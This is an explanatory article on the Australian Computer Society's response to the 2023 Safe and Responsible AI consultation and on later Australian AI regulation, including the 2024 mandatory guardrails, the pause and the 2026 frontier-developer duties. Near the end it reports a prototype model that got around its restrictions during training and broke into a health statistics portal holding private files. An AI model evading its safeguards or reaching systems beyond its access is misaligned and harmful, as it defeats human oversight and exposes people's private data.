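# The Australian Computer Society's response to the 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

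## What was the 2023 consultation, and who is the Australian Computer Society?

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) is a membership body for people who work in information technology in Australia. In 2023 it made a submission on *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper in which the federal government asked whether the country needed new rules for artificial intelligence (AI). In its interim response in January 2024, the government favoured rules scaled to risk. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which would have placed legal duties on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI, but it dropped them in 2025.

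### What the government asked

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released the discussion paper on 1 June 2023, about six months into the public excitement over ChatGPT. The National Science and Technology Council's *Rapid Response Report: Generative AI*, released the same day, set out the scientific background. The consultation did not include a draft law. In the media release for the launch, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic accepted that Australia already had some safeguards and asked whether they were "fit for purpose".

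The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran the consultation. It extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August, which gave people a little over nine weeks in total to respond.

Most of the risks that worried the government were already familiar. Gizmodo Australia's summary of the 42-page paper, *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023), listed deepfakes that could influence elections, misinformation, chatbots that encourage self-harm, breaches of privacy, and "hallucinations", the confident errors that generative AI produces. The paper also gave prominence to bias, with examples that a Senate committee later repeated in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*: predictions of reoffending that disproportionately affect minority groups, grading algorithms that favour students at higher-performing schools, and recruitment software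 that ranks men above women. The department also said, as the law firm Cornwalls quoted it in *Mind the Gap*, that a company that owns large, rich data sets can keep rivals out of a market.

The government was worried about the economic effects of Australian businesses' slow adoption of AI, which it attributed partly to low public trust. It therefore wanted rules that would reassure the public without discouraging investment. It also had to consider imports, since Australians use a great deal of AI built overseas. In a passage quoted in the iTnews article *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, the government described Australia as "a relatively small, open economy" whose access to overseas systems would depend on how well its rules matched those of other countries.

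In its summary of the paper, the Australian Government excluded national security, intellectual property, purely military uses of AI, and the effects of AI on the labour market and skills from the consultation. The last exclusion matters for ACS because skills are a large part of its business. Anyone who wanted to discuss the technology workforce had to do so indirectly, by addressing who would carry out the new safeguards. The paper left room for this, since its draft framework included training for the people who use AI systems.

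The department asked 20 questions. The second was about which risks Australia's existing regulation failed to cover. Australia had no law written specifically for AI, but privacy, consumer, competition, copyright, corporations, online safety, discrimination, administrative and criminal law all applied to some uses of it, as did sector rules for medical products, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services. Many of these laws apply after harm has occurred, and by January 2024 ministers had concluded, in the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), that existing laws probably did too little to prevent it.

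The department also asked what kind of instrument should fill any gap. Respondents could favour voluntary approaches, such as tools, frameworks and principles, or enforceable ones, such as laws and mandatory standards, or a mixture. An organisation that ignores a voluntary standard may lose customers or reputation, but it does not break the law by doing so. This is true of Australia's AI Ethics Principles of 2019, which include giving people a timely way to challenge an AI decision that significantly affects them. By contrast, a regulator or court can enforce a legal duty. For example, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, breached Australian privacy law by gathering Australians' biometric data from the internet without telling them, and it had to stop.

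### Risk-based and technology-neutral regulation

Seven of the 20 questions concerned risk-based regulation, and the government leaned towards it. Under a risk-based scheme, the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could cause more harm. The department offered a three-tier draft, which the law firm Sidley described in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

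| Tier | Kind of impact | Examples | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit checks for loans, generative AI in education and employment | Fuller self-assessment, human involvement at key points, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
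| High | Systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The heaviest duties, including external audits |

The tiers classify uses of AI, so the same technology can fall into more than one tier. A chatbot that points shoppers to the right service desk is low risk, while one that directs people to emergency services is medium risk. Sidley added that a similar chatbot in a medical setting could be high risk if it led to discrimination against vulnerable patients.

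The draft followed the European Union's proposed AI Act but left out the tier that banned "unacceptable" uses, such as social scoring by governments. However, the department asked whether any applications should be banned.

A risk-based scheme depends on sorting AI systems into the right tiers. Companies that assess their own products have a reason to put them in a lower tier. General-purpose systems are even harder to sort, because the developer of a large language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to recommend shoes or to advise on medication. The department asked a separate question about this problem.

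A technology-neutral rule addresses a harm or an outcome, whatever technology produces it. For example, under Australia's online safety law, the eSafety Commissioner, the regulator for online harms, can have intimate images removed when the person shown did not consent to them, whether the images came from a camera or an AI model. Parliament does not have to rewrite technology-neutral laws for each new tool, but it can be unclear whether an old rule fits a new case. In its interim response, the Australian Government said it was unclear whether someone who makes a deepfake could be liable under the general prohibition on misleading and deceptive conduct.

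A law can be both risk-based, with stricter rules where the risk is greater, and technology-neutral, with no technology singled out. For example, it could require every maker of medical equipment to test more thoroughly where failure would do more harm, whether the product is a mechanical pump or a diagnostic algorithm. Lawyers sometimes present the two approaches as rivals, however. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023) put technology neutrality, as the United Kingdom then proposed it, at one end of a range and China's rules for particular kinds of AI at the other, with the risk-based model as the "Goldilocks" option in between. That is a fair sketch of what governments were doing in 2023.

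In its last question, the department asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or legally required, and whether it should cover public or private bodies, developers or deployers. A respondent could therefore endorse the approach, as a great many did, without taking a position on the most contentious choice, which was whether to make it compulsory.

### Who responded

The consultation drew a large response for a technical policy paper. By 22 September 2023, when the Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023) appeared, the department had received more than 500 submissions and put the public ones on its website. The law firm HSF Kramer, which made a submission, counted 448 published by November 2023. The Senate committee later reported 447 published out of 510 received. About a fifth came from people writing in a personal capacity. The rest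 came from companies, industry bodies, universities, law firms, advocacy groups, health organisations and government agencies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response* also records 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

ACS was thus one voice among several hundred. It was an unusual one, because it does not fit neatly into any of those groups.

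### The Australian Computer Society

ACS calls itself "the voice of Australia's technology sector". Its members are individuals who work in industry, education, government and the community. ACS reported over 47,000 members in January 2024, in *Federal government makes important step in embracing AI* (2024), and over 41,000 in a media release of 15 July 2026 (ACS, 2026). Both figures are rounded minimums, but they suggest a fall of roughly 13 per cent in two and a half years, which ACS did not explain in either release. The federal government wants Australia to have 1.2 million technology workers by 2030, and 41,000 people would be only about 3 per cent of that. Some members are students who have not yet joined the workforce.

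ACS has individual members, unlike an industry association, which represents companies. Insurtech Australia, an industry association that also answered the discussion paper, is one example. Its *Submission to Discussion Paper* (2023) describes it as a not-for-profit association for insurance technology that advocates for a community of startups, insurers, investors and business accelerators. Its members would have to pay to comply with new AI rules. ACS's members are the people such companies employ, and a rule requiring trained or certified staff might well make their qualifications more valuable. However, ACS also aims to grow the technology sector, and its members include senior staff of large technology companies. Even so, its views should not be taken as those of Australian technology firms.

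The current ACS *Code of Professional Ethics* (2023), dated 14 March, is based on three values, honesty, trustworthiness and respect. In it, ACS tells members not to misrepresent their own or anyone else's capabilities and not to stay silent when they detect unprofessional conduct. The code took effect in late December 2023, according to *New ACS Code of Professional Ethics*, an article in the society's magazine *Information Age*. The consultation had closed more than four months earlier, so the code was finished or nearly finished, but not yet in force, when ACS made its submission.

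ACS explains in *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* how it enforces the code. Anyone can lodge a written complaint against a member, with evidence. If the complaint proves to have substance, it goes to a disciplinary committee that can impose sanctions, and in some circumstances the member can appeal. The code falls somewhere between the two kinds of instrument in the discussion paper, because it carries penalties but binds only people who have chosen to join ACS. It does not cover companies.

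Two other functions give the society influence beyond its membership. The first is accrediting degrees. ACS describes itself as the official accrediting body for degree courses in information and communications technology (ICT) in Australia. It accredits a course at a university's request, and only if the university can show that its graduates have the skills and knowledge employers require. It also offers specialist accreditation in cyber security and data science. Foreign bodies recognise its decisions through the Seoul Accord, an agreement under which accrediting organisations accept one another's standards. *Information Age* reported in *Seoul Accord extends ACS accreditation* that ACS accredits the computer science programs of all the country's major universities. The current ACS list of accredited programs includes a computer science degree in AI and machine learning at Adelaide University.

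The second function comes from the government. Some classes of visa require skilled migrants to have their skills formally assessed, and ACS generally does this for technology occupations on behalf of the Department of Home Affairs. It decides whether an applicant has the qualifications and experience that a technology job in Australia requires. The federal employment department, DEWR, monitors ACS and the other assessing authorities. ACS charges for its assessments, and from January 2027 the route for applicants who rely on prior learning will cost $1,551.

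ACS knows in detail what technology workers can do, and few other respondents to the consultation had comparable records. But it also earns money from assessing skills and depends on the government for part of that role, so it has an institutional interest in policies that treat formal recognition of skills as a safeguard.

The society's AI expertise is largely in its committees. For some years it has had an AI ethics committee, whose mission is to establish guidelines and principles for developing and using AI in Australia. One membership list, ACS's *Artificial intelligence Ethics Committee*, gives the chairs as Aurelie Jacquet, who led Australia's committee on international AI standards, and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney. The members include the AI researcher Toby Walsh. A second list, ACS's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics Committee Members*, has largely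 different members, including a data and AI specialist from Microsoft. It dates from 2023 or later, since one biography mentions an honour from that year.

By 2026 ACS had two further AI committees. *AI in Society Committee* describes one that examines the effects of AI on people, organisations and communities. *AI Technology Advancement Committee* describes the other, whose stated purpose is to speed up the development and adoption of AI. A separate *Professional Ethics Committee* deals with the conduct of technology professionals in general, and it reviewed the new code. Angela Kim, who chairs the AI in Society Committee, appears on both lists of the ethics committee's members. Neither list is dated, so they do not establish who sat on the ethics committee in mid-2023 or whether it helped with the submission.

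## What is known of the society's submission, and how did it compare with others?

This account relies on a media release that ACS published on 17 January 2024, the day the government released its interim response. The author did not consult the submission itself. In the release, Josh Griggs, then the society's interim chief executive, described the submission in one sentence, saying it had highlighted that "we need to be careful that regulation is consistent and co-ordinated", with the aim of enhancing Australia's capability safely and responsibly.

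Griggs's single sentence is good evidence that ACS asked for consistent and coordinated regulation, but it does not show how much weight the society gave that request in 2023. Griggs said the submission "also highlighted" this point, so ACS had presumably made others. The statement came more than five months after the consultation closed, in a release welcoming the government's reply, and ACS had reason to choose points that suited the occasion.

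The wording is also ambiguous. "Capability" could mean the skills of the technology workforce or the ability of Australian companies to build and use AI. "We need to be careful" sounds like a warning about badly made rules, but ACS may have been worried about duplicate obligations or gaps between laws, and those problems need different remedies.

The rest of the release gives the society's position in January 2024, which may differ from its 2023 submission. Griggs wanted the government's planned temporary expert group on guardrails to prioritise a "holistic approach", and called consultation with experts and industry leaders critical. ACS also welcomed the risk-based approach and asked for support for industry and for skills development alongside legislation. As a body that assesses skills, ACS probably raised these points in 2023 too, but some of its evidence was newer. Griggs supported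 the point about skills with a forecast that AI would change the roles of 75 per cent of Australian workers, a figure from the society's *Digital Pulse* report of November 2023, three months after submissions closed.

### What coordination means in practice

A single product can fall under several laws at once. *Applying and adopting the standard through examples*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published after the consultation, describes a fictional company called NewCo that has 50 employees and sells goods to the public. In one scenario, NewCo buys an off-the-shelf chatbot and launches it within a week, without testing it. The chatbot asks customers for personal information, including their gender, and offers unusually large discounts only to those who say they are male. The customer service team is unaware of the discounts and refuses to apply them at checkout.

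Three areas of law then apply to the same conversations:

- **Consumer law:** NewCo may have misled customers by offering a discount and not honouring it. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces this law.
- **Privacy law:** NewCo may have collected personal information that it did not need. This is a matter for the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).
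- **Discrimination law:** NewCo may have treated customers worse because of their gender. They can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission.

Without coordination, three bodies might ask NewCo for the same records and give it conflicting advice. NewCo may need to know which customers are women to check whether its chatbot treats them worse than men, yet privacy law pushes it to collect as little personal information as possible. Joint guidance could explain how to test for bias without accumulating sensitive data.

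Lawmakers have a similar problem. If one statute sets a standard for how companies explain automated decisions and a later AI law sets a different one, companies have to meet both. The issue is current because new privacy rules on some automated decisions apply from 10 December 2026, according to the Australian Government's *AI and Australian law*. *AI and Australian law* also lists many other laws that can apply to AI. For example, a biased system used on staff could also create a risk under work health and safety law, which treats discrimination as a hazard to mental health.

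Four regulators told the consultation that they were already coordinating. The ACCC, the OAIC, the eSafety Commissioner and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had formed the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG, in March 2022. Its members share information and run three working groups. One studies technologies such as algorithms and large language models, another pools data and research, and the third promotes "a consistent and coordinated approach to regulatory frameworks". That wording is very close to what Griggs said ACS had asked for, but "consistent" and "coordinated" are common words in policy documents, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If ACS wanted more than the regulators were already doing, the sentence in its release does not show what.

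The NewCo case shows a limit of the forum, which includes the consumer and privacy regulators but not the Human Rights Commission. Part of the privacy problem could also disappear for a slightly smaller company. NewCo's annual turnover is $3.5 million, and DP-REG explained that the Privacy Act generally covers private organisations only if their turnover is above $3 million.

Coordination also cannot give regulators a power that none of them has. DP-REG noted that ACMA could act against scam calls and text messages, but that no specific law dealt with identifying and blocking scams on digital platforms. If rival companies' pricing algorithms each learned to keep prices high, this would probably be legal unless the companies had agreed to it. The eSafety Commissioner could generally act only once a product was available to Australians, although developers make many of the important safety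 decisions earlier. Filling these gaps requires new law, and a respondent who asks only for coordination has not said whether to fill them.

### One AI Act or amended laws?

The request that ACS described is compatible with either a single AI Act or amendments to existing laws. An Act could make the rules consistent by putting them in one place, while amendments could do so by sparing companies a second set of duties. Other respondents who wanted consistent rules disagreed about which approach would work.

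DP-REG wanted the government to strengthen existing frameworks before it considered a separate regime for AI. It based its argument partly on the Privacy Act, which is technology-neutral. The regulators argued that detailed rules for one technology can suit some organisations badly and not cover others at all. Regulators have an obvious interest in keeping the laws they administer central to AI regulation, but they were also frank about those laws' shortcomings.

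The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) is comparable to ACS because it too represents individuals and had more than 50,000 members. In its *Safe and responsible AI Discussion Paper* (2023), AICD also asked for coordination, but specified that the government should coordinate decisions on AI, data governance and cyber security. It wanted the government to review and update existing laws first, and to consider how any AI rules would fit the planned changes to the Privacy Act before developing them. Unlike the sentence from ACS, this gave the government a specific test for any new proposal.

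The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, took a firmer position on enforcement. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a summary of its submission, it called for a "strengthened and precautionary approach" where existing laws proved insufficient. It wanted Parliament to expand current legislation and, where necessary, pass new targeted laws. It did not think a voluntary code would be enough, but it opposed a comprehensive AI Act.

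Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney in *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper*, did want an AI Act, but a narrow one. It would define key terms, such as what counts as the "reasons" for a decision made with AI, and let the minister issue and update more detailed rules. Most law would stay technology-neutral. They opposed both putting every legal duty on AI in a single statute and copying the text of the European Union's draft. They also asked for better coordination between federal departments and for harmonised rules across the federal, state and territory governments.

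The Australian Human Rights Commission took a similar position, though it supported an AI Act. *Australia Needs AI Regulation*, a summary of its submission, says that the government should first find the gaps in existing laws and update those laws where it can, so that the new Act covers only what remains. The full submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes that the body in charge of the Act also oversee the reviews of other laws, to keep the two efforts aligned. This plan for coordination is much more developed than anything in the ACS release.

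Supporters and opponents of an AI Act disagreed less than it appears. The Law Council would have accepted new statutes for particular problems, and the Human Technology Institute would have left most existing law in place. HSF Kramer found the same overlap in a sample of submissions, which commonly favoured both improving existing laws and adding targeted ones. National Australia Bank, for example, would have supported AI-specific rules only where they closed a gap without duplicating other regulation.

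The Australian Government reported in its summary of all the submissions that industry groups tended to prefer strengthening existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. Many respondents also wanted a "whole-of-government" approach to avoid fragmented regulation. ACS's one known request was therefore a common one, and it does not show whether the society preferred stronger existing laws or new ones. In January 2024, Griggs referred to "well designed legislation", which suggests that ACS accepted some role for statute by then. HSF Kramer reported that the government eventually chose to build on existing laws without a standalone AI Act in the National AI Plan of December 2025.

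### Who would be in charge?

To coordinate, regulators need a coordinator, or must at least agree on who leads. The Australian Human Rights Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent office that would help existing regulators build technical skill, monitor how organisations use AI, and advise government and business on complying with the law. Until that office existed, the commission wanted more funding for existing regulators. In the NewCo case, such a commissioner might have helped the consumer and privacy regulators understand how the chatbot came to favour men, while each still enforced its own law.

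Davis and colleagues recommended an almost identical office. They acknowledged that two of the three had been responsible for the Human Rights Commission's original recommendation in 2021, which makes the agreement less impressive. They added the coordinating task of drawing together policy from federal, state and territory departments.

In its *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* (2023), the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI), a national business association, proposed that existing regulators of fields such as medicines, vehicles and financial services assess the risks of AI in their own sectors and guide the organisations there. ACCI also favoured more formal coordination and information sharing between governments, partly to reduce duplication and over-regulation. A new commissioner could serve that purpose, but could also become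 another body that companies must answer to.

The only body ACS mentioned in its January release was the temporary expert group, which would advise the government and have no role in enforcement.

### Bans and voluntary measures

Coherent rules can also be either strict or lenient. The states and territories would be consistent if they all banned live facial recognition or if they all permitted it. Respondents who had to choose how strict the rules should be disagreed widely.

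In *Submission* (Floreani, 2023), the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch wanted human rights at the centre of AI regulation, backed by a federal Human Rights Charter and reform of the Privacy Act. The group generally opposed voluntary codes because it did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that runs in real time or compares one face with many.

Davis and colleagues took a more graduated approach to facial recognition. Their model law would require anyone developing or deploying the technology to assess its impact, and would prohibit high-risk uses with some exceptions. These included a tool that helps blind people read the emotions of those around them, academic research, and specific law enforcement and national security purposes, with extra protections. This would take more work to administer than an outright ban, but it would preserve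 low-risk uses such as unlocking a personal account.

ACCI did not support new AI laws or prohibitions "at this stage". It preferred to start with voluntary measures because AI was changing quickly and its members had reported no specific concerns about existing regulation beyond what was already under review. The lack of reported concerns is weak evidence that the public was well protected, because the people an AI system harms are often not the businesses that use it. ACCI was open to "guardrails" where identified risks and consultation with industry justified them. It also considered certification and accreditation "not appropriate at this stage", without specifying whether it meant AI products or the people who work on them. Most respondents took a different view of voluntary measures. The Australian Government found broad agreement that companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient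 for systems capable of causing harm.

ACCI and Digital Rights Watch agreed that Australia should align its approach with international frameworks, but for opposite reasons. ACCI feared that legislating early would put Australia out of step and burden its businesses, and it had in mind the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are not legally binding. Floreani expected alignment to make Australian regulation stronger. The choice of framework mattered a great deal because the European Union was then negotiating an AI Act that included bans. AICD thought that no overseas model yet had wide enough support, and cautioned against Australia "taking an advanced position". Griggs mentioned only Australia's own capability when describing the ACS submission.

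## What happened to mandatory guardrails, and where did the society stand?

The government responded to the consultation on 17 January 2024, and the law firm Mallesons summarised the response in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*. Ministers found existing laws inadequate and decided to regulate instead of relying only on companies' voluntary commitments. The rules would be risk-based and technology-neutral. Ministers put off deciding whether to amend existing laws or take another approach until they had consulted again.

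Alongside possible new duties on testing and transparency, the government wanted organisations to be accountable for their AI. According to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, this could mean "training for developers and deployers of AI systems" and "possible forms of certification". ACS accredits courses and assesses skills, so it had reason to like that wording, and it welcomed the interim response on the day it appeared.

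### The September 2024 proposals

With advice from the temporary expert group, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources developed these ideas into its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), released on 5 September. The same day, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which gave organisations similar guidance without legal force. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) said the standard would give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". The department more cautiously described the guardrails as options under consideration.

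The guardrails would have covered two kinds of AI. One was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes. The department proposed to include all such models, but asked whether a narrower definition would be better, such as one based on the amount of computation behind a model.

The other kind was AI that an organisation puts to a high-risk use. To decide whether a use was high-risk, the organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

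- a person's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, including through defamation, or something similarly significant to that person
- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law

It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. The department gave no scores or weights and wanted organisations to consider these points as a whole.

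### How a recruitment tool would have fared

The department used automated CV scanning as one of its examples. Suppose a software company sells a large employer a tool that reads job applications and decides which candidates are suitable.

The tool could infringe candidates' rights by discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, age or disability. The department cited a real résumé-review system that systematically disadvantaged women applying for software engineering jobs. Losing access to work is also a significant effect on a person, and the department suggested that recruitment without human intervention might count as such an effect. A biased tool harms groups as well as individuals. The risk to health is less obvious, and the risk to the wider economy depends on how many employers use the same product. The harm could be severe because an employer that receives thousands of applications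 can repeat one error thousands of times.

The department concluded that a CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job would be high-risk, but that a system that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data was unlikely to be.

Many products fall between the two. If 800 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, a ranking tool has in effect rejected the other 780, though its vendor might argue that the tool only ranks candidates and the recruiter makes the decision. The European Union exempts some AI systems that only do preparatory work, and the department was considering a similar exemption, whose wording would have mattered a great deal to vendors of ranking tools.

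Another weakness of the test was that an organisation judging severity could consider how well its existing measures reduced the risk. A vendor could therefore say that its own checks for bias had made the tool low-risk, and so avoid the legal duty to test for bias. The department did not explain how it would prevent this.

Once a tool counted as high-risk, all ten guardrails applied. The department divided the work between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. Applied to the CV scanner, its division looks roughly like this:

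| Guardrail | Software company (developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes its governance policies and documents staff training | Publishes who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identifies risks such as bias against women, and reduces them | Follows the instructions and manages risks in its own hiring |
| 3. Data governance and security | Checks the quality of the CVs used for training and records their origin | Checks and protects any data it adds |
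| 4. Testing and monitoring | Tests the tool before sale, including for fairness | Monitors the tool for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can understand it and intervene | Gives recruiters the skills to judge its output |
| 6. Informing people | Where technically feasible, builds in labels for any AI-generated content | Tells applicants that it uses AI to make decisions about them |
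| 7. Challenges | No separate duty | Gives rejected applicants a way to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explains the tool's capabilities, limits and risks | Reports incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Keeps records of design, training and testing | Keeps records of how it uses the tool |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Shows that the tool complies before anyone deploys it | May need a new assessment if it retrains the tool |

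The guardrails depend on one another. Suppose the software company trained its tool on ten years of CVs from a mostly male engineering team. Checking the training data might reveal the imbalance, and testing might show that the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. If both miss the problem, a rejected applicant can complain, but only if she knows the employer used AI. The employer can then report the problem to the software company, which may be the only party able to fix it.

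The tenth guardrail requires an assessment to show that an organisation has followed the other nine, but the department had not decided whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body should carry it out. The guardrail adds much less protection if developers certify their own products. The department acknowledged that the choice would depend partly on how many organisations had the expertise to do the work.

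The guardrails required the people overseeing a high-risk system to be "sufficiently qualified" to interpret its output, although the department did not specify a qualification. They also made organisations, not their employees, accountable for compliance. Both details matter to the society because its members are individual professionals.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three legal options without choosing one. It could add the guardrails to existing laws, sector by sector. It could write framework legislation, which would contain the definitions and guardrails but take effect only when Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. Or it could propose a new AI Act, with an independent regulator to fill the gaps between existing ones.

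The choice would have changed who was legally responsible for the CV scanner. Many existing laws place duties on businesses that use AI and not on those that develop it, so sector-by-sector amendments might have covered only the employer. Framework legislation would have given every regulator the same definition of high-risk AI but no new powers or penalties. An AI Act could have placed duties directly on the software company before it sold the tool.

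However, an Act could duplicate existing obligations, and setting up a regulator would take time and money. The department suggested exempting sectors with equivalent rules, such as AI in medical devices.

ACS had asked for consistent and coordinated regulation. In the department's analysis, sector-by-sector reform was the weakest option for achieving this, because agencies could adopt different definitions and the government would need a strong coordinating function to keep them aligned. Only an AI Act would make both definitions and enforcement consistent, but ACS's request for consistency does not by itself show that it wanted an Act.

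A search found no ACS response to the proposals paper, although the society may have made one. The consultation lasted four weeks, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). One was from the Australian Information Industry Association, which has a similar name but does not speak for ACS. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation but asked for a framework flexible enough to leave room for innovation.

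ACS made submission 56 to the Senate inquiry on adopting AI that year, but that alone does not establish its view of the guardrails.

### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

Husic left the portfolio in May 2025, before the government had legislated the guardrails. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended in an interim report that the government pause its plans for them.

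The commission wanted ministers to finish reviewing the gaps in existing law first, then try to fix any they found through better guidance or enforcement, or through technology-neutral amendments. Rules specific to AI would be a last resort. The commission was concerned that badly designed regulation would slow the adoption of AI and reduce Australia's potential productivity gains. It did not object to risk-based regulation as such, and the department had cited the commission's 2023 inquiry into data and digital technology in support of a risk-based approach.

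The commission's argument is strong in the case of the CV scanner. An employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks discrimination law whether it uses software or a prejudiced manager. If better guidance and enforcement can deal with discriminatory software, ten more duties may add cost without much benefit.

However, the department had already noted that people can struggle to prove a case under existing law, and a rejected applicant may find it very hard to show how a model reached its decision. A duty to test the tool before sale would apply even if no applicant ever discovered the bias. The commission's approach allowed such a duty, but only after the government had shown that other laws could not address the problem.

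ACS opposed the pause. In a media release on 8 August, ACS (2025) welcomed much of the commission's report, including its support for technology-neutral regulation, and agreed that existing laws had gaps. But Josh Griggs, by then the society's permanent chief executive, argued that delay "risks undermining public confidence and leaving industry in limbo". He wanted "clear, risk-based rules that evolve with the technology".

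The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about timing. The commission wanted the government to complete its reviews before imposing new duties. ACS wanted the government to close the gaps in the law while building skills and trust, and Griggs warned that a pause would also delay "sovereign capabilities", meaning Australia's ability to develop and run its own technology.

The argument about certainty is reasonable but incomplete. A company deciding whether to buy a CV scanner would like to know whether it will soon have to test the tool and keep records. But the government could also have removed much of that uncertainty by abandoning the guardrails. ACS needed the argument about public confidence to explain why rules would be better than no rules.

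In its release, the society offered little evidence that the guardrails would have made Australians trust AI more, or that a pause would make companies invest less. It cited a survey of 300 senior executives and more than 1,200 information technology professionals, but the results it quoted concerned skills shortages, digital work and the size of the digital economy. Those results support the society's case for training.

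ACS objected to pausing the guardrails, but it did not discuss the 2024 proposals' ten duties individually or choose between their three legal options.

### The National AI Plan

The government went further than pausing the mandatory guardrails and left them out of its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, relying instead on existing, technology-neutral law. It also announced an AI Safety Institute to test systems, monitor risks and support regulators.

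Academics were divided in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), a collection of comments on the plan. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing law and build on it, because this should avoid omissions and overlaps. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. This is a serious problem for any AI Act, though less so for a law that applies only to high-risk uses.

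Others worried about what the government had given up. Rajesh Johnsam of Flinders University feared that technology companies would conclude they could put profit before Australians' safety. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney noted that existing laws had failed to protect many sectors, including the news media, from the effects of digital platforms, and asked how the same laws would work for AI.

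ACS did not take up that dispute in its published response. In *Australia's New National AI Plan*, an article for its members, Griggs welcomed the plan and its aims of capturing opportunities, spreading benefits and keeping Australians safe. The only criticism was that "there needs to be a greater focus on skills investment". The article listed nine highlights, including data centres, help for small businesses and a chief AI officer in every federal agency. Neither Griggs's statement nor the list mentioned the guardrails, which ACS had objected to pausing less than four months earlier.

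Two of the nine highlights addressed similar topics: the AI Safety Institute and new guidance recommending labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. The sixth guardrail would have required organisations to use their best efforts to label such content from high-risk systems, but the plan only recommended labelling.

ACS's welcome for the plan as a whole is not evidence that it had come to support dropping mandatory guardrails. A list of highlights is unlikely to include dissent, and ACS may have criticised the decision elsewhere. It may also have preferred to press the government on skills once the argument over guardrails was lost.

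### Duties for frontier developers

Mandatory rules returned to the agenda in 2026, in a different form. In July, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Albanese expected legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027, according to *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* in Information Age. Information Age is the society's magazine, but the article is a news report, not a statement of the society's position.

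A security breach then changed the debate. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into part of an Australian health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the effect on government systems was minor but the delay was "completely unacceptable".

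On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and new duties for companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the companies would have to assess risks, publish their safety frameworks, maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and promptly report incidents to the regulator. The regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute and could impose significant penalties.

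The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government has therefore committed to considering such penalties, but not necessarily to introducing them.

A search turned up no ACS reaction to the November announcement.

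The new plan is much narrower than the 2024 proposals. The guardrails would have covered any organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI, as well as developers of general-purpose models, but the November duties apply only to frontier companies. Those duties also concentrate on safety and security, while the guardrails gave equal attention to everyday decisions about jobs, loans and public services.

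For frontier companies, however, the November plan is stricter in some respects. None of the ten guardrails clearly required a developer to tell the government about an incident. Deployers had to inform developers, and developers had to keep records that authorities could request. The conformity assessment came before a system went on the market, so it might not have caught a prototype that misbehaved during training. The November plan requires security controls throughout development and direct notification of incidents, the two areas where the OpenAI case exposed a gap.

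The announced duties would do little for a job applicant rejected by a CV scanner. If the scanner ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to submit the model to independent evaluation. But the duties do not require the employer to tell applicants that it uses AI or give them a way to challenge the result. They also do not require a smaller software company to test its recruitment tool for bias before selling it.

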